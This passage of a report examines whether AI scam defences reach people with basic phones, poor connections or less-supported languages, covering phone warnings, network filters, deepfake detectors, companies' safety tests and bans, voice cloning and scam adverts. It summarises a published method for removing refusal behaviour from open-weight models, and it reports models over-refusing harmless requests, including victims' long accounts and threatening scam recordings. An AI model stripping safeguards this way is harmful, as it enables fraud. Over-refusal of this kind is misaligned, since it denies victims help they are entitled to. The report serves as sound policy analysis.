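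The argument may also be flawed because defenders can translate too. A filter could translate a Telugu message into English before classifying it, just as a scammer translates English text into Telugu. This would probably work for a formal notice about a blocked bank account. It may fail for slang, mixed languages and voice messages, where a small change in wording can remove the clue that a message is a scam. The scammer also has the easier task, because he needs only one translation that sounds right, while the filter has to handle every message it receives. None of these studies tests scam filters with and without translation, so they don't show how much of the gap translation would close.

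## Do scam warnings reach people with basic phones, poor connections or less-supported languages?

The most capable scam warnings require a recent smartphone and are available in only some countries and languages. Filters inside the telephone network can protect people with basic phones, and some operators now provide them free. But these filters check calling patterns rather than what the caller says, and they don't stop scams that come through internet apps.

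### Going online adds scams before it adds experience

People who stay offline avoid online scams but still get fraudulent calls and texts. Women's World Banking reports that 47% of people who used digital financial services in Uganda said they had experienced an attempted fraud, based on a nationally representative survey. In GASA's 2025 survey of internet users, 70% said they had encountered a scam in the past year. A higher figure would be expected if internet use adds to the number of attempts, but the two surveys covered different groups and used different questions.

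Newly connected people may face many more scam attempts before they have learned to recognise them. In an invented example, someone with a basic phone gets 50 scam calls and texts a year and falls for one in 1,000, an average of 0.05 successful scams a year. A smartphone adds 100 online attempts a year. If the new user falls for one in 500 of these, the total rises to 0.25. If experience later cuts the online rate to one in 2,000, the total drops to 0.10, still twice the level with a basic phone.

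There is little direct evidence that newcomers are easier to cheat. The big international surveys recruit from online panels, which probably include few of them. The phone games that taught Ugandan customers about fraud reduced losses, so knowledge helps, and newcomers presumably have less of it. But long experience doesn't guarantee safety. Pew found that Americans under 30, who mostly grew up with the internet, were more likely than those over 65 to have lost money online.

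### Warnings on the phone

Google's Scam Detection for calls on Android phones relies on an AI model on the phone to analyse the conversation as it happens. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, if a caller asks for gift cards as payment for a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning.

Google's Scam Detection is off until the owner turns it on, according to the company's help page *Use Scam Detection*. It works only if the SIM card comes from a supported country and the phone is in one, and the page lists just the United States and 11 others. An Indian worker in Dubai who kept an Indian SIM would therefore get no warnings. Outside the United States, the owner also needs a Pixel 9 or later, and the cheaper Pixel 9a doesn't qualify.

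*Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026) reports that coverage had reached 15 markets by December 2026, with Singapore, Indonesia and Poland among the latest additions. These three and the 12 on the help page make up the 15, and none are in Africa or South America. Some Samsung Galaxy phones also have the feature in the United States, Canada, India and Japan. Android Authority's *Google's Scam Detection feature is expanding to even more Android brands* (2026) found signs in Google's phone app that Xiaomi owners might get it too, though that isn't an announcement. Google lists countries rather than languages, so a Tamil speaker in Chennai can't tell whether the warnings work on a call in Tamil.

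Memory is one reason these features need newer phones. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of scam detection in Korean, considered models with one to two billion parameters suitable for phones. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and the phone has to hold them in memory while the model runs. Two billion take up 4 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 1 gigabyte if compressed to 4 bits each. A cheap smartphone may have only 3 or 4 gigabytes for everything it does, and a basic phone has far less.

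*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, 2026) found that smaller language models were generally worse than larger ones at detecting scams, although well-written instructions helped the smaller models considerably. A phone maker can write those instructions once for all its customers.

Google's warnings for text messages cover more places. The company's *Staying One Step Ahead* says they are available in more than 20 countries and support languages including English, Arabic, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, and Sharma reports that they are now reaching India and Japan. A version that is better at spotting fake job offers and long romance scams launched on the latest flagship phones in the United States, Canada and Britain. Yet Houtti and colleagues found that job and other money-making scams were much more common in poorer countries.

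A third feature adds a "likely scam" label to notifications from popular chat apps. It is available only in English, according to Google's *Protect yourself with spam & scam detection on your Pixel phone*. Ubergizmo's *Your Pixel Phone Can Warn You About Likely Chat Scams* (2026) reports that Google extended it to more countries in September 2026, on the Pixel 6 and newer. A month later Google announced a worldwide expansion to brands including Xiaomi, OPPO, TECNO and Infinix, according to Simons's *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features* (2026). That expansion could matter more to poorer users than any of the Pixel features, because TECNO and Infinix sell many cheap phones in Africa. How much it helps them will depend on whether Google adds languages such as Swahili and Hausa.

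There are no independent figures on how many losses these warnings prevent. Google says that Android blocks or flags more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but that total includes ordinary spam. The company also cites a Counterpoint Research evaluation that found Android's AI protections the most comprehensive of any mobile platform, though having more features does not necessarily mean catching more scams.

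### Checks that don't depend on the language

Some protections verify a fact instead of interpreting a conversation, so they should work equally well in any language. Google has arranged with several banks, including Banco do Brasil, for Android to check with their apps whether the bank placed an incoming call. If it didn't, the phone hangs up and alerts the owner (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*). The customer needs an Android phone and a participating bank's app, and the check doesn't stop callers who pose as couriers or police officers.

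Android also blocks some of the steps that scammers talk people through. During a call with an unknown number, it stops the owner from switching on accessibility services or developer options, which could give a scammer more control of the phone. Pixels and some other phones now show a warning before a dialled code forwards the owner's calls to someone else. Forwarding the calls would let a scammer intercept security codes.

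Some of these protections need only a fairly recent phone. Fake-call detection, which helps identify scammers impersonating someone in the owner's contacts, is available worldwide on Android 12 and newer. It had flagged more than a million suspected calls by December 2026, six months after its launch. But hiding payment screens while the owner shares the screen through the Chrome browser requires Android 15. The latest additions to Advanced Protection, an optional set of stricter security settings, require Android 17, according to *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026). Many cheap phones stop getting new Android versions after a year or two, so their owners may have to buy another phone to get these features.

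### Filters in the telephone network

An operator can filter calls on its own computers before they reach customers, so customers don't need a smartphone. Airtel launched such a filter in India in September 2024. It covered all customers free of charge, and Airtel said it was flagging 100 million spam calls and 3 million spam texts a day (Airtel, 2024).

GSMA's *Airtel use case* (2025) lists some of the signals the filter uses, including how fast a number sends calls and texts, how many calls it receives compared with how many it makes, how often a SIM card moves between devices, and unusual geographical patterns. If a number calls 600 people in 20 cities in a day and gets two calls back, the filter can flag it without analysing its conversations. It should therefore detect a call centre working in Telugu as easily as one working in English.

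This method also makes predictable errors. It may flag a clinic that phones 300 patients about their appointments but miss a scammer who calls five carefully chosen people a day from an ordinary SIM card. It may also miss a scammer who clones a grandson's voice, because that scam needs only one call. The filter should work better against the Kenyan scam in which a caller claims to have sent mobile money by mistake, if the scammer repeats it many times and keeps changing SIM cards.

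Scam alerts help only customers who can read them. Airtel provides alerts in ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu, but only on Android phones. A Telugu speaker with a basic phone therefore gets the same detection but may not be able to read the alert. Blocking a call outright avoids this problem, though a mistake means the customer misses a legitimate call. The mobile operator O2 has a free service that blocks calls it flags as fraudulent before the phone rings. Hiya (2026), which supplies the technology, expects the service to stop 3 million scam calls a week.

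Bell Canada now detects spoofed calls, in which the caller fakes the displayed number. The service works on any Android phone or iPhone and covers several Bell brands, including the discount brand Lucky Mobile, according to Telecompaper's *Bell launches AI-powered spoofed call detection service*. In France, Bouygues Telecom is also building AI call filtering into its network, according to France Mobiles' *Bouygues Telecom veut mettre fin aux appels indésirables avec une IA*.

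All the figures for network filters come from operators, their suppliers or their trade body. GSMA's *Airtel* concludes that network filters can protect subscribers whom filters on internet platforms can't reach. It also says that comparing cost with outcome is impractical because customers get the service free. But an operator could still measure the outcome by starting the filter a few months later for a random tenth of its customers and comparing how much each group lost to scams. Without such a test, the number of flagged calls shows how active a filter is but not whether it reduces losses.

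The table shows how unevenly these tools were available in late 2026:

| Tool | Countries and languages | What the customer needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's warnings during calls | 15 markets, none in Africa or South America | A recent Pixel or, in four countries, some Samsung phones | Built in, but off by default |
| Google's warnings in text messages | More than 20 countries and at least six languages | An Android phone with Google Messages | Built in |
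| Google's labels on chat notifications | Expanding worldwide; help page lists English only | Pixel 6 or newer, with other brands to follow | Built in |
| Google's fake-call detection | Worldwide | Android 12 or newer | Built in |
| Verified bank calls | Customers of participating banks | An Android phone with the bank's app | Built in |
| Airtel's network filter | India, with alerts in ten Indian languages | Any phone; Android for local-language alerts | Free and automatic |
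| O2's call blocking | O2's customers | Any phone | Free |
| Bell's spoofed-call detection | Canada | An Android phone or iPhone | Included automatically |

Airtel customers who speak a widely used Indian language are better covered than their incomes would suggest. Nothing in the table would cover a Hausa speaker in northern Nigeria with a basic phone. Local operators may have their own filters, as Airtel does in Kenya, but Women's World Banking notes that AI-powered fraud detection is concentrated in high-income markets and well-resourced institutions.

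### What each tool reveals about its users

On-device detection analyses the most sensitive material, the conversation itself, but keeps it on the phone. Google says it doesn't store a call's audio or transcript or send them anywhere, and never analyses calls with the owner's contacts. The phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes afterwards to tell the other person that the feature is on.

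Using a larger model in the cloud requires sending messages off the phone. Google Messages has a new opt-in mode in which Gemini models on Google's servers assess conversations with unknown senders. Google says encryption and an isolated computing environment prevent even its own staff from seeing the content. In principle, this could bring better detection to cheaper phones, but it needs a data connection, and people have to trust Google's description of how it works.

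A network filter can work without the content of calls, but it analyses who contacts whom, when and how often. Airtel's filter covers every customer automatically, including people who would have declined it. Operators already need such records to run the network and bill customers, but using them to judge people's behaviour goes beyond those purposes.

*Detecting Elder Fraud Without Surveilling Elders* argues that an opt-in system running on the phone resolves the conflict between privacy and protection better than policy alone. But such a system can miss the people it is meant to help, because someone who struggles with a phone's settings is unlikely to find the feature and turn it on, and a basic phone doesn't have it. Automatic network filters reach both groups but give them less choice.

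### Detecting a cloned voice on a bad line

Synthetic speech detectors check for traces that the generating software leaves in the sound, so they don't need to process the meaning of the words. They still often do worse in languages missing from their training data, and poor audio can cause even more errors.

*AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to distinguish fake speech made by 47 generators from real speech by more than 11,000 people. It compares the five best systems in 58 languages using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for real and fake speech. The mean score was 81.7% in languages with fewer than 100 clips in the training and development data, and 86.8% in those with at least 1,000. The winning system scored 90.2% and 91.8%, so a good detector can nearly close the gap. The amount of data in a language explained little of the variation in scores between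 languages.

Other tests confirm that a detector's performance depends on whether a language is new to it, rather than on whether the language is low-resource. In *SpeechFake* (2025), detectors trained only on English and Chinese did noticeably worse in French and Hindi, though French has plenty of digital speech. *HQ-MPSD* (2025) used recordings in which only part of the speech was fake. The best detector had an error rate of 0.29% in English, but every system did considerably worse in seven unfamiliar languages. Knowing a region's languages isn't enough by itself either, since in *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026) an audio model built for South-East Asian languages was worse at detecting fakes in them than a general-purpose model.

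These are equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Guessing would give 50%. *DeepFense* (2026) shows that the rates can vary unpredictably across 23 languages. In Swahili, detectors based on one speech model had error rates of about 15%, while those based on two others had about 2%. With different training data, German was the hardest language for every system, with error rates of 29% to 36%, and Estonian and Maltese were consistently easy.

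One recent detector showed almost no gap between languages in its maker's own test. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports error rates of 0.44% in English, 0.35% in Chinese and at most 0.10% in ten other languages. Icelandic had too few real recordings for a reliable result, and the test included no Hindi. The test used a research dataset, so the results may not carry over to ordinary phone calls.

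A call or voice message loses detail when software compresses it to use less data. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured the effect on seven detectors. One of them had these error rates on recordings collected from the internet:

| Audio | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 7.5% |
| Compressed to 96 kilobits per second | 9.2% |
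| 48 kilobits per second | 9.9% |
| 24 kilobits per second | 13.3% |
| 12 kilobits per second | 27.4% |
| Compressed with AI-based methods (average of seven) | 25.4% |

Engineers have designed some AI-based audio compression methods for very slow connections. Some detectors wrongly flag real speech as fake because they have learned to treat the marks of this compression as a sign of forgery. Older mobile networks also carry speech at low data rates, around 12 kilobits per second, though with different compression methods. People with poor connections are therefore likely to get the audio on which detectors make the most mistakes.

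Suppose that one call in 1,000 contains a cloned voice. A detector with an error rate of 27.4% would wrongly flag about 274 of every 1,000 calls and still miss the clone more than a quarter of the time. The ARCAS detector wrongly flagged 0.42% of real speech, which would mean about four false alarms per 1,000 calls. That might be tolerable in a system that screens every call, but the higher error rate would make the warnings useless.

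Better training can reduce the errors that compression causes in detecting fake recordings. Abdullah and colleagues trained a detector on pairs of original and compressed recordings. Its average error rate under AI-based compression was 12.8%, compared with 28.7% for existing systems. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression* (2026) used a simpler method based on four measurements of the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract, and the error rate stayed nearly constant across seven types of phone line and compression. This method is meant to help experts explain in court why a recording is fake, and it isn't accurate enough to work as a detector by itself.

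It is unclear how accents affect these detectors. Xie and colleagues, for instance, grouped regional varieties under one language, so a good score in English doesn't show how well a system handles English as spoken in Lagos or Chennai.

Language seems to matter less for detecting deepfake videos. *BabelFake* (2026) tested detectors on videos in five languages, including English, French, Italian and Spanish, and no language was consistently the hardest. The best detector's AUC ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84, so it would miss many fakes in every language.

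### Asking a chatbot

Someone who suspects a message is a scam can ask a chatbot about it. On many Android phones, they can also circle the text or submit a screenshot, and Google uses AI and information from the web to assess it. The chatbot can run in a data centre, so the phone needs little memory, but it needs a screen and a data connection. The person also has to suspect something first, and Women's World Banking cites a finding that 52% of consumers targeted by fraud in 2025 didn't realise it until the harm was done.

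Topcuoglu found that large language models coped better than specialised classifiers with unfamiliar kinds of scam. However, they have trouble with scams that begin innocently. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) gave GPT-5 and several other models real scam messages from Reddit and asked for a one-word verdict. All of them struggled with romance scams and wrong-number scams, which may open with a message like "Hi Anna, are we still on for Friday?" Someone who described three weeks of chat and a request to invest would probably get a better answer than someone who pasted in the first message.

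The small phishing test by Hasan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how advice might differ by language. Claude Sonnet 4 had its highest false-alarm rate in Bangla, at 31%, compared with 2% in English. The figures imply that the model caught all nine phishing emails in Bangla and eight of nine in English.

False alarms do less harm when people ask only about messages they already suspect. If half of those messages were scams, the model would be right about 97% of the time when it labeled a message a scam in English, and 77% of the time in Bangla. A Bangla speaker would still get useful advice, but would sometimes ignore a real message from a bank or employer.

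Chatbots can detect scam calls very well in a less-researched language. In Eren and colleagues' test on Turkish phone calls, the average F1 was above 99% with transcripts and 97% with recordings. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed six of the 50 scam calls in audio form, while GPT-4o missed none.

Most of the extra misses happened because some models refused to process recordings that contained swearing, extortion or a fake police officer's threats. These models usually accepted the same words as text. People who can't read or write well are more likely to need help with a recording than with a transcript, and they need that help most when a call is threatening.

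## Do AI companies' safety efforts cover these populations?

AI companies' safety efforts cover these populations only partly. The large companies test in a few widely spoken languages whether their models refuse harmful requests, and they ban the scam networks they find. A ban protects people everywhere, because a scammer can't use a banned account against anyone. But the companies publish little that would show whether Swahili speakers or people over 70 get as much protection as everyone else. Social platforms, where many scams begin, have a further problem, because they can earn money from scammers' adverts.

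### What the companies test before a release

Companies usually release a new model with a system card or model card that describes its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes tests using harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, covering 16 areas of the company's usage policy. The model responded harmlessly 94.7% of the time without extra instructions and 99.5% of the time on Anthropic's chat service, where it follows standing safety instructions.

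The seven languages don't include Spanish, Bengali, Indonesian, Swahili or Telugu. Anthropic tests general ability in more languages. The same card covers GMMLU, a knowledge test available in 42 languages, including Swahili.

The card gives one combined result for all seven languages, which could hide a weak one. If the model scored 96% in six languages and 86.7% in the seventh, the average would still be 94.7%. In February 2026, Anthropic had published separate results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6:

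| Language | Harmful requests that got a harmful response | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% |
| Mandarin | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% |

English speakers got harmful help most easily, while Arabic and Hindi speakers were about three times as likely as English speakers to have a harmless request refused. All these rates are low, partly because, as Anthropic acknowledged, the test had become too easy to reveal much. By the release of Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic was publishing only the combined result.

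Anthropic also wrote a harder test for Opus 4.6, with 140,000 prompts, but ran it only in English. Its harmful requests hid their purpose better, as a scammer's would. Its harmless requests included long explanations, which made some older models more likely to refuse them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of them, compared with 0.09% of ordinary harmless requests, because it treated a detailed backstory as a sign of deception. This could affect a fraud victim who gives a long account of what happened before asking for help. Opus 4.6 refused only 0.04% in English, but without the same test in Hindi or Arabic, nobody outside the company can tell whether it does as well in those languages.

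The companies' tests do include fraud. In one that Anthropic describes, a simulated user asked Claude Opus 4.7 for ordinary tips on a dating profile, then tried to get it to invent professional credentials to win a victim's trust. The model helped with the profile but not with the credentials. This shows that the model can detect when a conversation turns towards fraud, but a real scammer could invent the credentials himself and ask only for friendly messages. Gressel and colleagues, who studied the scam compounds, found that models readily helped write such messages.

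In another test, a user asked Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 for approved organisations, to guess people's ethnicity from their identity photos so that different groups would face different fraud checks. According to Anthropic, the model refused and said the design would be illegal in major jurisdictions and that fraudsters could exploit it.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than its predecessor when someone asks it to commit fraud as an agent, but doesn't say which languages this applies to. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, for a model older than the current Gemini 4 series, includes a multilingual safety test but gives results only as changes from the previous model. A 3.9-point improvement in text safety could therefore mean that unsafe answers fell from 40% to 36.1% or from 5% to 1.1%.

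The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, ran safety tests on its R1 model in far more languages, and published results for each of the 50 in its 2025 *Nature* paper on the model. R1 is well behind DeepSeek's current models, so the results are of little use for judging what scammers can download now, but they show that a developer can test this many languages.

| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | DeepSeek (R1) |
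|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is fraud tested? | Yes, including a romance scam | Yes, for agents | Not disclosed | No separate result disclosed |
| Languages of safety tests | Seven | Not disclosed with the fraud result | Several, names not disclosed | 50 |
| Results for each language? | In February 2026; combined in June and September | Not disclosed with the fraud result | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Test built around older or inexperienced users? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; under-18s covered | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

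The companies do consider vulnerable people, despite what the last row might suggest. Anthropic tests separately for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to users under 18. Older people come up mainly in tests for prejudice. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Anthropic uses, includes questions that check whether a model assumes, without evidence, that a grandfather rather than his grandson has trouble with a phone. Avoiding that stereotype is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether the model would help a grandfather who wrote that his bank had asked him to move his savings to a safe account.

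A test of that kind would examine how a model responds to a victim, who might not use the word "scam", might leave out the most important detail, and might be defending the caller. Most published tests instead examine how a model responds to someone who wants its help to do harm.

### What the companies find when they look for scammers

AI companies also look for criminals among their users. OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 threat reports describe a wide range of targets, including American men with medical jobs, wealthy people in Latin America and members of WhatsApp investment groups. The reports repeatedly mention translation from Chinese.

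These networks have also targeted people outside rich countries. A group that OpenAI called "Operation Date Bait", probably based in Cambodia, invented a high-end dating service for young Indonesian men interested in luxury. Customers chose a woman and a type of relationship from a list. According to Briefly's *OpenAI shares details from thwarted romance scams, fake law firms*, the scammers used ChatGPT to design a logo, generate images of women who didn't exist, and get tax advice. OpenAI estimated that the scheme was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Digital Watch's *AI misuse in online scams involving OpenAI models* places it among several romance and "task" scams in which AI-written messages built an emotional bond before the scammers asked for payment.

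Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes a bot on the messaging app Telegram that helped romance scammers write to their victims and was advertised as offering Claude as its emotionally intelligent option. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month, and the targets included people in the United States, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic's direct customer was a supplier to scammers, so closing the bot's access to Claude could affect many of them at once.

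The companies find such networks partly through their own monitoring and partly through tips. WhatsApp, for example, tipped off OpenAI about the Cambodian network that forged passports. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, said it had closed 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. Such cooperation helps because the AI company can see the scammer drafting a message, while the messaging company can see how many strangers receive it.

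Anthropic (2025) reports that it banned 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025. It banned 1.45 million in the second half of the year. These totals cover every kind of violation and aren't broken down by offence or language, so readers can't tell how many of the accounts belonged to scammers or whom the scammers were targeting. In the second half, banned users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 1,700 of its decisions. The reversals give some idea of how often Anthropic bans accounts by mistake, but not of how often it fails to ban accounts that break its rules.

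### Why threat reports can't show what the companies missed

A report on banned networks includes only those that an investigation found. Nobody knows how many networks were operating, so the number missed is also unknown. An increase in bans could mean that the company got better at finding scammers or that more scammers were using its model.

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by checking how many from one catch reappear in a second. The same method could estimate the number of scam networks, but the information on how many networks two companies both found is missing. Suppose that OpenAI finds 40 networks, WhatsApp finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. WhatsApp has then found a quarter of OpenAI's 40, so if the companies searched independently, it probably found about a quarter of all networks. The total would then be about 200, of which the two companies together found 80.

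But the companies don't search independently. If WhatsApp had tipped off OpenAI about five of the 10 shared cases, OpenAI would have found only 35 by itself, including five that WhatsApp also found. WhatsApp would then have found one in seven of those 35, and the estimated total would be 350. These figures are invented, but they show that sharing tips can make the companies look more thorough than they are. Outsiders can correct for this only if the companies publish how they found each network.

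The networks that companies miss probably also differ from the ones they catch. An investigator may notice odd instructions in English or Chinese more easily than in Hausa. Tips come from partners, and a bank in Singapore is more likely to know whom to call at OpenAI than a savings cooperative in rural Kenya. If so, the reports would undercount scams in the languages whose speakers have the least protection from other defences. No study has tested this directly, and the Indonesian case shows that companies find some schemes outside the languages of the richest countries.

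Criminals who run a model on their own computers never appear in the reports at all.

### Voice cloning

A voice-cloning company can make misuse harder by checking that the owner of a voice has agreed to have it cloned. The strongest common method is to display a sentence, record the person reading it aloud, and compare the recording with the sample to be cloned. A scammer who has only a few clips of someone's grandson from social media can't easily pass this test. The weakest method is to have the customer tick a box promising that they have permission.

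In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published an assessment of voice-cloning products from six companies. The products it tested from ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify had no technical check that the speaker had consented. With these products, Consumer Reports researchers could clone a voice from publicly available audio by ticking a box or making a similar promise. Descript and Resemble AI took more effective steps, but Consumer Reports found possible ways around them.

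The assessment covered a small part of the industry and didn't measure how many scammers used the products, which the companies may have changed since. The result still matters for everyone because a scammer needs only one service with weak checks. If five companies required a spoken statement and the sixth required only a ticked box, the scammer would use the sixth, and could even use a voice cloned there to read out the statement the other five require.

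This weakness doesn't by itself expose speakers of one language more than another, but its effect is likely to be greatest among people who depend on calls and voice messages, such as those who can't read well, and among older people, whom scammers already target more often by impersonating relatives. A company could tighten consent checks to protect these groups without knowing who the victims will be. But a scammer can skip any such check by running a model such as OmniVoice on his own computer.

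### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can change these numbers, and they can run the model without an account, so the developer can't monitor their conversations or ban them.

Removing the safeguards takes less skill than one might expect. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models. They gave each model harmful and harmless requests and recorded its internal calculations as long lists of numbers. Subtracting the average list for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gave them a "direction" closely tied to refusal. When they adjusted a model's weights so that it could not use this direction, it stopped refusing most harmful requests but kept nearly all of its other abilities.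 The method needs no new examples of harmful answers and little computing power.

Some safeguards are not included when a model is downloaded. DeepSeek uses a separate filter to check conversations on its own service, and it reported in *Nature* that R1 was considerably less safe without this filter. People who download R1 do not have such a filter unless they build one.

Open-weight models can help these groups as well as harm them. A scammer can adapt one to write better Amharic, and nobody will refuse his request. But researchers can also adapt one to recognise abuse or fraud in Amharic, which an AI company might never consider worth the effort. SEALGuard, the classifier for South-East Asian languages, started from an existing language model. Defences take longer to reach people, though, because researchers have to persuade a bank, phone company or messaging app to install them, while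 a scammer can use his model immediately.

### Platforms that carry the adverts

Many scams reach people through social media before any chatbot can refuse a request or warn them. Platforms can remove a scam wherever it appears, but they need people or software that can understand it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many human moderators they have for each official EU language. X's first report, from 2023, listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German, 52 for French and one for Dutch, which has more than 20 million speakers. These numbers are old and cover all kinds of content, not only scams. A small team may be enough if software handles most moderation well, but safety classifiers also tend to be weaker outside English.

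The law also leaves out languages that aren't official in any EU country, so Russian speakers in Estonia and Turkish speakers in Germany can't look up how many moderators read their language. The reports describe moderation for the EU, so people in Kenya, India or Brazil can't rely on them either.

Having enough moderators is of limited use if a company lets suspicious adverts run. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*. Meta had projected in late 2024 that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. According to one document, Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. That would be about four for each of its roughly 3.5 billion daily users.

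According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold more, as a deterrent. If 1,000 advertisers each had an accurately estimated 90% chance of being fraudsters, about 900 would be fraudsters, and the rule would ban none of them. A lower threshold would stop more fraud but also remove more honest businesses. Safety classifiers involve the same trade-off, but Meta also earns money from every fraudster it doesn't ban.

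Reuters also reported that people who clicked on scam adverts were likely to see more of them, because Meta's system selects adverts according to users' interests. This could make exposure very unequal, even between people with the same income and language. For example, if two neighbours each see one scam advert in their first week and only one clicks, perhaps because she needs work, she might see 20 over the next month while her neighbour sees two. The system could concentrate scams on her in this way without any data showing that she is poor or inexperienced.

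Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view of its work. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate rough and overly inclusive because it also counted many legitimate adverts. He said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The fall in reports may mean that people see fewer scams, but it can also happen because they recognise fewer of them or give up on reporting. Meta hasn't broken down the 58% fall by language or income.

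In September 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on whether to update its rule against impersonating governments and businesses, or take other action, to address ad-optimisation practices that may further impersonation scams. These practices determine which users a platform shows an advert to. The request places no new duty on platforms, and any resulting measure would apply in the United States.

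### Money and partnerships

Some companies fund work aimed directly at these groups. OpenAI and AARP announced a partnership in 2025 to teach older adults about AI, including how to use ChatGPT to check a suspicious message. Google's charitable arm has committed $5 million to a programme that aims to train three million people in South-East Asia to recognise scams. The commitment amounts to less than $2 per person. In July 2025 Google announced $3 million for Masakhane, a network of researchers who build technology for African languages.

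Good language data could improve scam filters, but it also improves translation and speech tools for everyone, including scammers. There is better evidence for training, since the telephone games in Uganda reduced losses in a randomised study. It is unknown whether these particular programmes reduce losses. Such programmes usually count the people who took a course, which doesn't show whether those people lost less money to fraud.

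These sums are small compared with the revenue from scam adverts. Reuters reported that Meta was earning about $7 billion a year from the riskiest ones alone. At that rate, it would have earned the equivalent of Google's $5 million in about six hours. This compares two different companies, and grants are only a small part of what either spends on safety, but it suggests how little of the known spending is aimed at these groups.

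### How convincing is the companies' case?

The companies can argue that protection at the source is fairer than protection for particular groups. A ban or an improvement to a model takes effect in every country on the same day, even for people who have a basic phone, don't read English or have never heard of OpenAI. The Indonesian dating scheme supports this argument. If it was cheating 300 people a month and the ban stopped it for two months, 600 people kept their money without doing anything.

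The main weakness of bans is that they may not last. A network that opens new accounts within a day loses almost nothing, and the company may never again detect one that switches to a downloaded model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish figures on what banned scammers did next, which would be difficult to collect. Bans probably do the most damage to operations that depend on the best models or have built a service, such as the Telegram bot, around one company's product.

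The companies also point out that their models are improving, as in OpenAI's result on fraud requests. Anthropic (2026) reports a similar improvement in a test that gives a model control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of the tasks, compared with 58.9% for Haiku 4.5.

However, newer models aren't always more cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 79.5% of the same tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, refused 87.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused the smallest share of malicious requests among the models compared in the company's agent tests. The model also gave the most help with legitimate security work, so some of the difference reflects a choice to refuse less. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards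 in its products.

How a scammer gets access to a model also matters. Fable 5.1 responded harmfully to 5.3% of harmful requests when developers used it without extra instructions, but to 0.5% on Anthropic's own chat service. These rates don't measure help with fraud, because Anthropic graded strictly and most of the decline from Opus 5 involved questions about illegal drugs. But they show that safety on a company's own website may not carry over to every product built on its model.

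AI companies can also be criticised for giving fraud less priority than other risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes special safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and organisations must apply for access to the version with fewer restrictions. One outside firm sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,700 prompts to test its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also tested the model for mass persuasion, using 16 scenarios about influence operations and a simulated influence campaign, but it doesn't list fraud among the fields with special safeguards. The company can reasonably reply that a biological weapon could kill far more people than any scam. It is also easier to block a request for a pathogen than a request for a friendly message for use in a scam. But fraud already causes large losses, and the people least able to absorb them have little influence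 over what AI companies test.

In a change to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. The same reasoning applies to languages and users that a test leaves out. A model might protect a Telugu speaker with a basic education well, but a high score on expert-written prompts in seven other languages is not much evidence that it does.

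## Which measures narrow the gap?

Letters and automated phone calls are the measures with the best evidence, and neither needs a smartphone or an internet connection. In randomised trials, both reduced the share of people who paid scammers. One-off warnings and lists of tips have done worse. Some mainly help educated people, so they could lower total losses while widening the gap between groups. Delays and limits on payments make sense in theory, but there is less evidence for them.

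### Letters to people who have already paid

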